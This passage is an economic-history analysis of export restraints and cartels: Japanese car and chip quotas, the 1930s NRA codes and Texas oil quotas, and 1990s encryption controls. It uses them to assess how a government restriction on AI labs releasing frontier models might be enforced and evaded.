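Two other papers give reasons to expect a smaller gain. *Vers under Imperfect Competition and Foreign Direct Investment* (de Melo and Tarr) found that new production in the United States reduces the exporters' scarcity gain. *Do exporters gain from voluntary export restraints?* (de Melo and Winters) argues that a limit can hurt the exporting country by pushing workers and capital out of one of its most productive industries, although that country's carmakers may still do well.

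### After Washington stopped asking

On 1 March 1985 President Reagan announced that the United States was no longer requesting a limit. Four weeks later MITI said it would keep one anyway, with a ceiling of 2.3 million cars. This suggests that American pressure may not have been the only reason the carmakers complied.

Atsumi thinks Japan kept the limit because it was wary of another trade dispute, which is plausible given that Congress had nearly passed restrictions of its own. MITI may also have wanted to keep its control over exports. A less convincing explanation is that the carmakers had come to like the limit. When MITI raised the ceiling by 24 percent, imports rose even more and exceeded the new ceiling by almost 100,000 cars, the largest overshoot of the period. Firms that valued scarcity would have increased exports more slowly.

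By 1987 the carmakers had little reason to object to the limit, since exports were falling below the ceiling as cars built in American factories replaced them. MITI cut the ceiling to 1.65 million in 1992, but exports that year were already down to 1.58 million. The limit ended in March 1994, when new world trade rules were about to ban such arrangements. It lasted 13 years but was probably tight for no more than about six of them, so it is weak evidence that firms will put up with a strict limit for long.

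### How far the comparison fits AI labs

A Japanese carmaker under the limit could still sell hundreds of thousands of cars at higher prices, but a lab that withholds a model sells none of it to the public. That is a limit of zero, at which the foreign firm in the example earned nothing. The lab still earns money from its older models and from any customers the government lets it serve, but it would gain the most from scarcity of its newest model.

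The limited previews of June 2026 were closer to the car quota than a complete block would be. If a lab can serve only 20 customers, it has a reason to choose those who will pay most, just as carmakers chose to ship more expensive cars. If a government allowed this, labs would lose less money by withholding, which would make withholding easier to enforce. But the government might not like the result, because the highest bidders may not be the hospitals or power companies that most need help with their defences.

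The effect that Harris and Krishna described should also be weaker, because it depends on a restricted firm being unable to serve its rival's customers. MITI's quotas covered all the passenger cars a firm exported to the United States, whereas the June restrictions covered only the newest models. If Anthropic had raised the price of its older models in late June, OpenAI could have sold more of GPT-5.5 to the customers who left, as long as it had enough chips. A cap on each lab's total sales would reduce competition much more, but it would do little for security.

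For a lab, the closest equivalent of an American factory might be a service. If a restriction covers access to a model but allows internal use, a lab could sell the model's results, such as finished software or a list of flaws in a customer's code. Customers would get part of what the government was withholding, and the lab would need human staff or its own agents to run the model on their behalf. This could be much safer than general access, because outsiders could not give the model instructions directly. The lab would also lose less money by withholding the model.

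If officials based each lab's share of access on how many customers it already had, labs would sign up customers at a loss before a restriction began, much as carmakers may have shipped cars to protect their quotas. Labs would also have a reason to launch a new model early, before the government had finished testing it.

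## The US–Japan semiconductor agreement of 1986

In 1986 Japan's trade ministry, MITI, had to stop Japanese chip makers from selling too cheaply abroad. MITI had little trouble enforcing its export quotas on carmakers, because cars are easy to count, but many chip makers ignored the ministry until the United States retaliated. Once they complied, they made a lot of money, and so did Korean firms that the agreement did not cover.

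### Dumping complaints and what Japan promised

The dispute was mainly about DRAMs, the memory chips that hold a computer's data while it works. One maker's DRAM is about as good as another's, so buyers choose largely on price. Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, reports that between 1978 and 1986 the Japanese share of the market rose from under 30 percent to about 75 percent, while the American share fell from 70 to 20 percent. In 1985 computer sales dropped and chip prices collapsed. Of the American firms that sold DRAMs to other companies, only Texas Instruments and Micron kept making them. According to Tech Monitor, American memory makers lost $2 billion in 1985 and 1986, and their Japanese competitors reportedly lost $4 billion.

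In June 1985 Micron, a small firm in Idaho, accused Japanese makers of dumping DRAMs, a kind of memory chip. In American trade law, dumping means selling abroad for less than the home price or less than an official estimate of costs plus profit. Three larger American firms filed a similar complaint about EPROMs, another kind of memory chip, and the Commerce Department opened its own case on newer DRAMs. The department's preliminary findings implied duties of about 20 to 109 percent on those newer DRAMs.

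Japan settled to avoid the duties. The two governments signed a five-year agreement on 2 September 1986, which appears in GATT's *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United* (1986). GATT, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was the forerunner of the WTO. The agreement and a secret side letter had three main parts:

- Each quarter, the Commerce Department set a minimum American price for each Japanese firm, based on that firm's own costs. A low-cost firm could therefore charge less than a high-cost one.
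- MITI would "monitor, as appropriate" the prices of chips that Japanese firms exported to other countries. American chip makers had insisted on this, because otherwise Japanese firms could have dumped their chips in those markets.
- In the side letter, Japan recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would have slightly over 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years. They had 8.5 percent at the time.

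The last two parts were vague. The US government treated both as firm commitments, but Japan denied that it had guaranteed a market share, and MITI later denied responsibility for preventing dumping in third countries.

### Undercutting, tariffs and output cuts

The Commerce Department based its first minimum prices on old production data. By late September 1986 the American price of a 256K DRAM, then the standard size, had almost doubled, while chips in Asia stayed cheap. In his longer history, *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996), Irwin recounts stories of traders who flew chips to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them across the border by car. A trunk held about 25,000 chips, so a $2 price gap was worth $50,000 a trip.

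MITI had no legal power to set prices or output, so it relied on "administrative guidance", requests that firms usually had good reason to follow. But in the first few months many firms kept producing and selling as before. Texas Instruments' Japanese subsidiary was reportedly among the least cooperative, although its parent stood to gain from higher prices.

In January 1987 MITI lowered the value above which a shipment needed an export licence from ¥1 million to ¥50,000, because some exporters had been splitting contracts to avoid the check. GATT's *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), a panel report on a European complaint about the agreement, records that applications almost doubled and some licences took up to three months. MITI said it never refused a licence because of price, but a three-month delay is a serious problem for a product that may be outdated within a few years.

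MITI also told makers to cut output. According to a Japanese government paper that the panel quotes, MITI asked for output 23 percent below its late-1986 level in the first quarter of 1987 and 32 percent below that level in the second. Irwin puts the first cut at 10 percent, possibly measured from a different starting point.

The US government still thought Japan was breaking the agreement. In March 1987 the CIA lured sales agents of the Japanese firm Oki into selling DRAMs below the minimum price in Hong Kong, and American officials showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators. On 17 April President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. Officials attributed $135 million of this to dumping in third countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on market access.

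A penalty on a whole industry does little to deter any one firm. If one firm's undercutting led to tariffs that cost ten equal firms $100 million, that firm would bear only $10 million. But MITI collected each maker's costs and export prices, so it could identify a firm that was undercutting and pressure it directly. Japan told the GATT panel that monitoring also "helped to stamp out suspicion among companies that others were cheating". Some MITI officials were reportedly pleased with the tariffs because they gave firms a reason to listen to MITI.

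The United States supplied the panel with European contract prices for 256K DRAMs, which rose soon after the tariffs:

| Date | Price in Europe | Stage of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 1986 | $2.50 | Two weeks after signing |
| 8 December 1986 | $1.75 | Firms still undercutting |
| 12 January 1987 | $2.30 | MITI tightening export licensing |
| 6 April 1987 | $1.90 | After MITI's requests to cut output |
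| 20 April 1987 | $2.15 | Three days after the US tariffs |
| 5 October 1987 | $2.75 | Tariffs and output guidance in place |

The price rose by 45 percent in the six months after 6 April, although DRAM prices normally fall as a chip gets older. Demand and exchange rates also affected prices, and the panel found no clear overall picture in the data. The output cuts may have mattered more than the tariffs, since the cuts would have taken time to reduce stocks. In November 1987 the US government accepted that the dumping had stopped and lifted the last of the tariffs it had imposed in response.

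In March 1988 the panel ruled that MITI's controls on sales to third countries broke GATT's rules on export restrictions. MITI's requests were not legally binding, but the panel treated them as restrictions because firms had strong reasons to comply and the controls depended on government action. Japan later told GATT that it would check these export prices only after shipment (Raghavan, 1989, *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*). By the panel's standard, the request to OpenAI in June 2026 would probably count as a restriction too.

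### The shortage of 1988

The US price of a 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Computer makers needed many more chips, and the output cuts had discouraged Japanese firms from adding capacity. Market analysts estimated that Japanese makers earned $1.2 billion in 1988 from the newer 1M DRAM alone. The two remaining American makers did well too. DRAMs brought in as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits that year, and Micron's sales were six times their 1986 level.

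EPROMs also had minimum prices, but their prices did not jump as DRAM prices did. American firms had never left the EPROM market, so the Japanese share was much lower. This fits the residual-demand model, in which a restricted group with a larger market share can raise prices further. It also suggests that DRAM prices would have risen less if more American firms had still been making DRAMs.

MITI intervened less from 1989, yet American DRAM prices stayed well above the official minimums, so the minimums can't explain why prices were so high. Irwin sees signs that Japanese makers were now colluding. MITI's quarterly forecasts of supply and demand had given them a common guide to how much to produce, and they had seen how profitable it was to limit output. Prices may also have stayed high partly because new factories take time to build.

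Park (2009), in *An empirical evaluation of the 1986 Semiconductor Trade Arrangement*, tested for collusion by estimating what it cost to make a 1M DRAM. Chip makers learn from experience, so producing more now lowers their later costs. If a chip costs $10 to make and the experience saves $4 on later chips, a firm that isn't colluding might sell it for as little as $6. Park found that Japanese prices were far above the equivalent of $6 but, on average, below the equivalent of $10, the current cost of production. Park concluded that the agreement had helped the firms to collude.

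This is hard to reconcile with a profit of $1.2 billion on the same chip, unless 1988 was much better than the average Park measured. But both estimates suggest Japanese firms were competing less than they would have without the agreement. They had undercut each other until MITI and the US government made them stop, and then they seem to have preferred the result. In terms of the withholding game, joint restraint was more profitable than free competition, but the firms needed a government to organise it.

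### American computer makers and the 1991 renewal

Firms that bought memory chips paid for these profits. Singapore told the GATT panel that DRAM prices there had risen from $1.80 to at least $2.70 and that deliveries took up to three months instead of four to six weeks. Small firms without long-term contracts suffered most. The price floor did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers had an advantage over foreign ones (Baldwin 1994, *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*).

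Irwin cites a rough estimate that chip buyers in the United States lost $1.2 billion, while American chip makers gained $260 million and foreign makers gained $835 million. By the same estimate, the agreement added about 2,300 American chip jobs, at a net cost of about $400,000 per job. Another rough calculation suggests that computer manufacturers lost one job for each job the agreement saved in DRAM production.

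American computer makers had complained since the first minimum prices were set, but they did not organise until the shortage. In early 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded the Computer Systems Policy Project to lobby for their industry. US trade officials, who until then had mostly taken advice on chips from the chip makers' association, now told the two groups to settle their differences before the agreement came up for renewal.

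In October 1990 the groups announced a compromise. They said the rules against dumping had succeeded and asked the government to stop setting minimum prices. The chip makers kept the target of a 20 percent foreign share of the Japanese market, with an extra year to reach it. This target cost the computer makers nothing. The new agreement of June 1991 largely followed this plan. It moved the target from the side letter into the main text, but described the figure as "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". The United States lifted its remaining tariffs. Foreign firms reached 20.2 percent of the Japanese market in the last quarter of 1992.

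Pressure from customers ended the minimum prices, even though the Japanese firms were complying. An AI restriction could end the same way. Companies that want a withheld model may have more influence in Washington than the lab that made it, particularly if they can show that foreign rivals have a similar model.

### How Samsung and other Korean makers got in

Korean firms could sell at the higher prices without cutting their output. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, the leading makers moved on to the next generation of chips in 1987 and 1988, which left a shortage of the older ones. Samsung concentrated on 256K DRAMs and made a net profit of 320 billion won in one year, about $400 million at the time.

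But Samsung had entered the market before the agreement. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years* reports that Samsung developed a 64K DRAM in 1983 and built factories in six months instead of the usual two or three years, and that this cut its technology gap with the leaders from ten years to four. Samsung also licensed technology from Micron in 1984, a year before Micron's dumping complaint. By the time Japan signed the agreement, Samsung had developed a 256K chip.

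The South Korean government helped as well. From 1986, a state research institute worked with the country's three main chip companies on a 4M DRAM, two generations beyond the 256K chip, according to the Korean Cultural Center (2026). The United States and Japan had just agreed to avoid policies that encouraged excessive chip-making capacity, but South Korea had made no such commitment.

Demand is another explanation for Korean growth. Asia Business Daily's *The Key Figures Behind Korea's D-RAM Success* credits a 1987 boom in personal computers with wiping out Samsung's accumulated chip losses, and does not give the agreement as a reason. That boom would have raised chip prices even without the agreement. But Japanese firms, which held about three quarters of the market, would probably have met more of the extra demand if MITI had not been asking them to cut output.

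The agreement therefore didn't create the Korean industry, but it probably helped it grow faster. Irwin writes that higher prices accelerated the entry of Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. Park concludes more cautiously that the agreement may have let later entrants gain market share quickly and compete in research on the next generation of chips. If the output cuts caused only half of the $1.30 increase in the American price of a 256K chip, a Korean maker selling at that price would still have earned an extra 65 cents per chip, which it could have spent on developing the next generation.

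By the mid-1990s Samsung had overtaken Toshiba as the world's largest DRAM maker. After Micron filed a dumping complaint against Korean chipmakers in 1992, South Korea offered the United States a deal modelled on the Japanese one. Micron opposed it because it expected high duties instead, and US officials let the offer drop. The final duty on Samsung was only 0.74 percent.

The Japanese firms mostly complied with the restriction once MITI enforced it, and their compliance helped fund the competitor that overtook them. An AI restriction would be most likely to help fund a competitor in the same way if it caused a shortage of something an outside lab could already supply. Keeping older models on sale, as in June 2026, prevents such a shortage only until customers no longer want those models.

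Unlike Samsung, an outside lab that gives its model away would not earn scarcity profits. But it could still raise money from investors who expected the restriction to last, and Z.ai's share price jumped while Fable 5 was off the market.

Asmat (2019), in *Collusion Along the Learning Curve*, a study of a DRAM cartel, argues that collusion is harder to sustain on a new generation of chips than on an old one. Makers still have a lot to learn about producing a new chip, so a firm that breaks the agreement and produces more also lowers its future costs. Similarly, a lab that releases a model early may learn from its users how to improve the next one, which gives it a reason to defect besides the immediate sales.

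## US industry codes and Texas oil quotas from the 1930s

Japan limited its car and chip exports under pressure from a foreign government. In the 1930s the US government backed limits among American firms, which is closer to what it did in June 2026. Firms in many industries were breaking the government-approved codes within a year, but oil quotas kept prices up for almost four decades. The quotas also failed at first, and worked only after the federal government began checking oil as it left Texas.

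### How the industry codes worked

Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act in June 1933, when many people blamed the Depression on "cut-throat" competition. Each industry wrote a code of fair competition, which became law once the president signed it. Taylor and Klein (2008), in *An Anatomy of a Cartel*, count 765 codes. More than 400 required firms to file their prices with a code authority and give notice of any change, so that rivals could match a price cut immediately. The steel code banned new blast furnaces, and the hosiery code required weekly shipping reports. In exchange for these limits on competition, every industry had to raise wages.

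A firm that broke its code risked a fine of up to $500 or six months in prison, and each day of violation counted as a separate offence. At the suggested minimum wage of 40 cents an hour, $500 paid for 1,250 hours of work. But officials relied more on the Blue Eagle, an emblem that complying firms could display in their windows and advertisements. President Roosevelt asked consumers to buy only from firms that displayed it. When Henry Ford refused to sign the car industry's code, newspapers attacked him and several state governments stopped buying Fords.

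In Taylor and Klein's simplest model, a firm complies if

θ₁B + θ₂F ≥ (D − C) + γ.

B is the business the firm would lose without the Blue Eagle, and F is its loss from a fine or prison sentence. θ₁ and θ₂ are the firm's estimates of how likely each penalty is. As in the withholding game, D − C is the gain from defecting while the others comply. γ is the cost of complying, mainly the higher wages.

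Suppose a firm could gain $2,000 by undercutting its rivals and save $1,000 in wages. Losing the emblem would cost it $10,000, and the fine would be $5,000. If it expects a 20 percent chance of each penalty, the expected loss is $3,000, just enough to make it comply. If it learns that each chance is only 2 percent, the expected loss falls to $300 and it defects. If customers stop caring about the emblem, the chance of a fine would have to be 60 percent to make the firm comply.

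The emblem could also discourage firms from responding to a rival's violation by breaking the code themselves, but only while customers took the boycott seriously. If one of ten firms lost its Blue Eagle and $9,000 of business, the other nine would gain an average of $1,000 each, as long as they kept their own emblems. Taylor and Klein call this the "good-patriot" effect.

### How violations spread in 1934

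The National Recovery Administration, which ran the codes, set up a compliance division in October 1933 with 54 offices and about 1,400 staff. Local officials could investigate and persuade, but only Washington could take away a Blue Eagle. For a fine or prison sentence, the agency had to refer the case to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission. Taylor and Klein report how far complaints had got by May 1935:

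| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaints that local offices processed | 155,102 |
| Valid complaints that they handled by persuasion or threats | 88,872 |
| Cases they sent to Washington | 7,136 |
| Cases that went on to the agency's lawyers | 2,064 |
| Cases that reached a court | 564 |

Only about one complaint in 275 led to a court case, and firms could read about the weak enforcement in the newspapers. In December 1933 the compliance board in Lincoln, Nebraska, resigned because Washington had done nothing about the cases the board had sent. The board estimated that only 30 percent of local firms were complying, although almost all displayed the Blue Eagle. Complaints about violations peaked in April and May 1934.

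Taylor and Klein argue that firms had overestimated enforcement from the start, and that it had not become weaker. Firms that expected the least punishment broke the codes first, and when nothing happened to them, others lowered their estimates and followed. An official who ran the lumber code described a similar sequence. Most firms complied for months out of fear, but violators who went unpunished became "more brazen and outspoken" and encouraged their neighbours to join them.

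Taylor and Klein measured firms' faith in the Blue Eagle by checking 200 advertisements a week in eight newspapers for the emblem. The share displaying it peaked at 44 percent in autumn 1933, then fell to about 22 percent by January 1934 and 5 percent a year later. When the emblem was common, industries restricted output more and there were fewer complaints of violations. But Taylor and Klein acknowledge that firms may have dropped the emblem because the codes were already failing. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of violations, since a firm that has given up on enforcement has little reason to complain.

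In early 1934, officials tried to frighten firms with a few prominent cases. A day after critics publicly attacked the agency's weak enforcement, it called for 12 large firms to lose their Blue Eagles and referred 11 cases for prosecution. Its lawyers feared the act would not survive in court, so they looked for sympathetic judges. In constitutional cases, 80 percent of Democratic judges ruled for the agency, while 71 percent of Republican judges ruled against it. The agency may have avoided some defeats by being cautious, but it left most violators alone. The Supreme Court ruled the act unconstitutional in May 1935, about a year after many of the codes had broken down.

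### Cost differences and the rules that worked

In *Failed Cooperation in Heterogeneous Industries Under the National Recovery Administration*, Alexander (1997) puts more of the blame on cost differences between firms. In some industries, a majority of small, high-cost firms wrote a code that suited them and expected the government to impose it on their low-cost rivals. The head of the macaroni code spent 1934 asking officials to prosecute large firms for allegedly breaking its price rules. In January 1935 he wrote that members no longer believed his assurances that the code was enforceable.

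Alexander also compared industries, using the change in average factory size between 1929 and 1933 as a rough measure of cost differences between firms. Profits tended to do worse where these differences were larger. Cost differences are a better explanation of which firms were most likely to defect than of why violations spread in the spring of 1934, because the differences existed from the start. Low-cost firms probably wanted to undercut the code all along, and they learned that they could when violations went unpunished.

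Taylor (2007), in *Cartel Code Attributes and Cartel Performance*, used monthly data on 66 industries to find out which code rules worked. Output growth was lower while codes were in force. Industries cut output most successfully if their codes limited new capacity, set production quotas or required firms to file data with a central board. But data filing stopped helping after the wave of violations in spring 1934, probably because detecting cheating does little good if nobody punishes it.

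Limits on new capacity mattered, which is a little surprising because many factories had spare capacity during the Depression. Perhaps the industries that could agree on such limits were better at cooperating. Schuldt and Taylor (2018), in *Cartel Attributes and Cartel Performance*, found that industries with existing trade associations were more successful at reducing output or raising prices, which fits this explanation.

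Other studies disagree about how much the codes achieved. Krepps (1997), in *Another Look At The Impact Of The National Industrial Recovery Act*, found no effect of the codes on the gap between prices and costs and suggested that many provisions were unenforceable. Taylor's finding of lower output could still be right if higher wages absorbed the higher prices. Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth (2013), in *Cementing the case for collusion under the National Recovery Administration*, found evidence of collusion in individual cement plants' records from 1929 to 1935. The codes probably worked for a while in some industries and hardly at all in others.

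### The oil glut in East Texas

Prospectors discovered the East Texas oil field in October 1930. Underground oil flows towards any well that lowers the pressure, and under American law it belonged to whoever brought it to the surface. Each firm therefore had a reason to pump before its neighbours did. Rapid pumping used up the natural pressure and left oil trapped. A federal board estimated that competing firms recovered 20 to 25 percent of a field's oil, while controlled pumping could recover 85 to 90 percent. So oil producers could gain from a joint limit on pumping even if it did not raise the price.

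Large firms gained the most from limits on pumping, according to *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984). If pumping one more barrel a day adds 20 cents to the total cost of pumping the rest of the field's oil, a firm that produces half of the field's oil bears about 10 cents, and a firm that produces 1 percent bears 0.2 cents. Small firms could also drain their neighbours' oil. Seven firms in East Texas with a combined 94 acres pumped 50,000 barrels a day, or about 530 per acre, when the field's average was 10 per acre. They went to court to stop the state from limiting their output.

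Libecap and Wiggins compared five oil fields in Texas and Oklahoma. They measured concentration by the effective number of firms, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would make a field equally concentrated. To calculate it, they squared each firm's share, added the squares, and divided 1 by the total.

| Field | Effective number of firms | What it took to limit output |
|---|---|---|
| Yates | 1.9 | A private agreement |
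| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | A private agreement at first, then state regulation |
| Hendrick | 10.0 | State regulation |
| Seminole | 14.0 | State regulation |
| East Texas | 64.6 | Troops, and later federal controls |

Five fields are a small sample, but Oklahoma City's history supports the pattern. As the field spread under the city, 57 more firms started producing there within about two years, most of them with fewer than five wells. Violations increased, and the firms that broke the rules or challenged them in court were all small.

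The Railroad Commission, a state agency that also regulated oil, was responsible for limiting output in Texas. It employed one engineer and no geologists, and some of its inspectors took bribes, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission. It issued its first orders for the East Texas field in April 1931, but operators ignored them or got courts to block them. In August, when the field was producing 738,000 barrels a day, the governor declared martial law and shut the field down.

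The commission then set a limit of 400,000 barrels a day for the field and 225 for each well. According to *The Oil Wars*, a history by the state library, the price of crude jumped from 2 cents to 85 cents a barrel almost overnight. But a quota for each well gave firms a reason to drill more wells. At 225 barrels each, about 1,780 wells were enough to reach the field's limit. Firms drilled about 110 new wells a week for the next year and a half, and by the end of 1932 the commission had cut the quota to 37 barrels per well.

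Texas law also guaranteed 40 barrels a day to wells that needed a pump, so firms put pumps on wells that flowed without them, at $3,500 per well. A congressional committee later blamed the quota rules for 23,000 unnecessary wells, which cost about $600 million at $26,000 each. Even the concession of a 40-barrel guarantee did not win over the small firms, and output rose to more than a million barrels a day in May 1933.

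A limit on AI models could cause similar waste if it rationed the wrong thing. For example, if the government capped each new model at 20 customers, a lab could train several slightly different models and serve 20 customers with each.

### Stopping hot oil at the state line

Producers of "hot oil", which exceeded the legal quotas, built fake houses around wells, hid small refineries in remote places and used secret valves to divert oil into storage tanks, according to KUT's *The Disconnect*. In 1931 the two largest firms in East Texas, Humble and Gulf, refused to buy hot oil and paid more to producers who kept to their quotas. This failed to control the field, probably because other refineries were still willing to buy it.

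President Roosevelt banned interstate shipments of hot oil in July 1933, using his powers under the Recovery Act. According to *Historical Transformations in the Oil Price Regime*, illegal sales continued through hidden pipelines and night-time production. More than a year later, Time's *Boiling Oil* reported from Kilgore, a town in the middle of the field, that at least 100,000 barrels of hot oil a day were still flowing. Officials there had just begun to require a certificate of legality, called a tender, for every interstate shipment.

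In January 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the ban because Congress had given the president this power without a clear standard for using it. Congress then imposed the ban itself in the Connally Act of 22 February. The act, as it appears in the U.S. Code (2006), defines oil produced in breach of state limits as "contraband oil", which the government can seize. The president can require certificates for all oil leaving a particular area, and carriers can refuse oil that has no certificate. According to GovInfo's text, a federal board must offer a hearing before it can refuse a certificate. This is more protection than Anthropic had when it received its licence letter.

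Checking shipments was much easier than checking wells. By early 1933 East Texas had more than 10,000 wells. Twenty inspectors each visiting five wells a day would have needed at least 100 days to see them all, and a producer could have opened a hidden valve as soon as they left. But most of the oil had to leave by pipeline or rail. The same inspectors could watch those routes every day, and the companies that ran them had a legitimate business to lose.

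Texas and the federal government also divided the work sensibly, with Texas setting the quotas and Washington making it hard to sell excess oil in other states. The 1933 ban had the same aim but was much less effective until officials started demanding certificates, so the certificates may have mattered more than the ban.

### Sharing the cuts and keeping out foreign oil

Quotas in Texas alone would have helped producers in other states take its customers. *The Political Economy of Crude Oil Cartelization in the United States, 1933–1972* (Libecap, 1989) explains how the oil states avoided this. Each month the federal Bureau of Mines forecast national demand for oil and divided it among the states. Each state's agency used its share as a quota and divided it among the state's wells. The states also signed an interstate compact, which officially had nothing to do with prices, partly because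 its members feared breaking antitrust law.

Libecap found that the oil states shared the output cuts that held prices up. Popular histories often credit Texas with cutting its own output whenever more oil reached the market, but he found that Texas politics made this impossible. In *Political Constraints on Government Cartelization*, Smith and Libecap (2001) write that quotas in Texas favoured high-cost producers, which reduced the cartel's total profit. But these quotas also kept enough producers willing to cooperate. The arrangement survived a 36 percent jump in American oil reserves between 1938 and 1939, when new fields in Illinois were adding to supply. Illinois producers accepted stricter limits partly because they feared that the federal government would step in.

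Foreign oil was a bigger problem. After the Second World War, the Texas commission tried and failed to bring Mexico and Venezuela into the system, according to Phenomenal World (2020). Crude oil imports rose from 2 percent of American production in 1937 to 11 percent in 1955.

The earlier leakage method shows why this mattered. Suppose a 1 percent increase in the price of oil cuts demand by 0.2 percent and increases imports by 2 percent. Foreign suppliers would replace about a sixth of any oil American producers withheld if imports were at their 1937 level, and half if imports were at their 1955 level.

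State agencies lobbied Congress for import controls, and in 1959 President Eisenhower made import quotas mandatory. As long as a quota is binding, foreign suppliers cannot sell more oil in the US when the price rises, so imports cannot replace the withheld oil. American consumers paid higher prices as a result.

The system ended because of growing demand, not cheating. By 1972 there was no surplus left to hold back. On 16 March Texas allowed its producers to pump at 100 percent of the permitted rate, according to The Texas Observer (2008). OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that had modelled itself partly on the Texas commission, soon had more influence over the price.

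### What AI labs have in common with oil producers

Frontier AI has few firms, as the Yates field did. If four labs had 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the market, the effective number of firms would be 3.3, which was low enough for a private agreement in the oil fields. But the firms at Yates wanted a limit because pumping slowly saved them money and recovered more oil. Labs may have no such reason to withhold models. In that case, having few firms mainly helps the government, because it has fewer to watch.

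It also means each lab will hear how the government treats the others. Thousands of firms took months to learn that punishment under the Recovery Act was unlikely, but a few labs could learn this from a single case. The government's quick action against Anthropic probably made the other labs expect punishment, but letting one prominent violation pass could end that expectation just as quickly.

Differences between labs are a greater risk. The macaroni code failed partly because small firms wrote the rules for large, low-cost firms, which did better without the rules. Something similar could happen if trailing labs persuaded the government to restrict only models more capable than their own. The leading lab would then lose the most by complying and have the most reason to fight the rules.

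Cloud companies could play the role that pipelines played in Texas. A lab needs an enormous number of chips to serve a popular model, and many labs rent at least some of them. The government could require cloud companies to see a certificate before running a restricted model for the public. This would make punishment more reliable, because the cloud company could cut off the model even if the lab refused to. It would add little to detection, since major model releases are easy to notice anyway.

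The check would be weaker against a company such as Google, which runs its own data centres. It would also be harder to apply to training and internal use. A cloud company can measure how much computing a customer uses, but it can't easily tell whether the customer is training a model, testing one or using one to write code.

Labs are in the weakest position on outside supply. The government could tell American cloud companies not to host Chinese models, which would work somewhat like an import quota. But the oil quotas only had to protect producers' sales in the United States, while a restriction meant to stop cyberattacks also has to work against attackers abroad.

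## US export controls on encryption software in the 1990s

The US government limited exports of strong encryption for most of the 1990s, even though software could leave the country over a telephone line. Hot oil had been easier for inspectors to stop because most of it left Texas by pipeline or rail. The big American software companies complied with the encryption rules, although most disliked them, and the government eventually relaxed the rules without any of these companies having openly defied it.

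### Forty-bit keys

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a number, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many.

US law classed strong encryption as a munition, so an exporter needed a State Department licence that named the customer. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department agreed on an easier route with RSA Data Security, a maker of encryption software. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that this route covered products that used approved algorithms and keys of no more than 40 bits. Banks and the foreign branches of American companies could usually get stronger encryption.

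Encryption with 40-bit keys soon looked weak. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days on one $83,000 computer, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). That computer could try every 40-bit key in 15 days, but would have needed about 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key.

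### Weaker versions for foreigners, and for many Americans

Netscape sold a web browser with 128-bit keys in North America and offered a 40-bit version for download. The downloadable version had to be weak because foreigners could get it, but most Americans used it too because it was more convenient. Anthropic had a similar problem in June 2026, when it could not tell which of its users were foreign. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 with a 40-bit module worldwide. American customers could replace the module, but the National Research Council expected many wouldn't.

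Lotus made two editions of Notes, its software for group work. In 1996 it gave the international edition 64-bit keys, but attached 24 of the 64 bits to each message in a form that only the US government could read. The government had to search for only 40 bits, while anyone else faced a search about 17 million times as long. The recipient's copy of Notes refused to decrypt a message if someone had removed the attached bits. *Re: Lotus Notes* (Kaufman, 1996) gives the company's explanation of the scheme and states that Lotus still opposed the export controls.

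Many companies avoided making a stronger version of their software for the US and a weaker one for export. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and a second version added marketing and support costs. Foreign customers would also know that they were getting the weaker version. The controls therefore weakened products sold in the US, where the law set no limit on encryption. Diffie and Landau argue that the government came to use the controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for their effect abroad.

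### Why the companies lobbied instead of defecting

A company that exported strong encryption illegally would have gained little and risked a lot. Most customers bought Notes or a browser for other features, so companies could still sell nearly all of their product abroad without it. Suppose strong encryption would have raised a company's foreign sales by 5 percent for a year, but the company would have lost a year of foreign sales if officials found out. A 5 percent chance of detection would have been enough to deter it. A lab that withholds a whole model gives up much more, so deterring it from releasing the model takes a stronger threat.

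The companies wanted the limit lifted for everyone, and they had a good reason to complain through a trade association, which could do so without exposing any one of them. Several told the National Research Council in confidence that they feared criticising the controls publicly would hurt their next licence application.

In late 1996 the government divided the companies by offering two years of fairly free exports of 56-bit products to those that promised to develop key recovery, which lets someone other than the user unlock encrypted data. More than 60 companies submitted plans. Even a company that disliked the policy had a reason to accept, because a rival that accepted could sell stronger products abroad. In September 1998, before the two years were up, the government relaxed the 56-bit limit more generally.

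American companies could also get around the controls legally. They could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which then added the encryption. RSA announced that it would fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) lists RSA and Sun among the American companies that bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad.

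### What a count of foreign products can show

Hoffman and colleagues, based at George Washington University and the security company Network Associates, counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in the previous count in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used algorithms that support keys longer than 56 bits. Britain made the most products, followed by Germany and Canada.

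The researchers updated the count in three weeks by posting requests on mailing lists, reading trade publications and searching the web. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry lobbying group, paid for part of the work, though that doesn't make the count wrong. A longer search would probably have found more products. But the increase of 149 may overstate growth, because some of the products could have been on sale before the previous count. For example, five came from a Mexican company founded in 1996.

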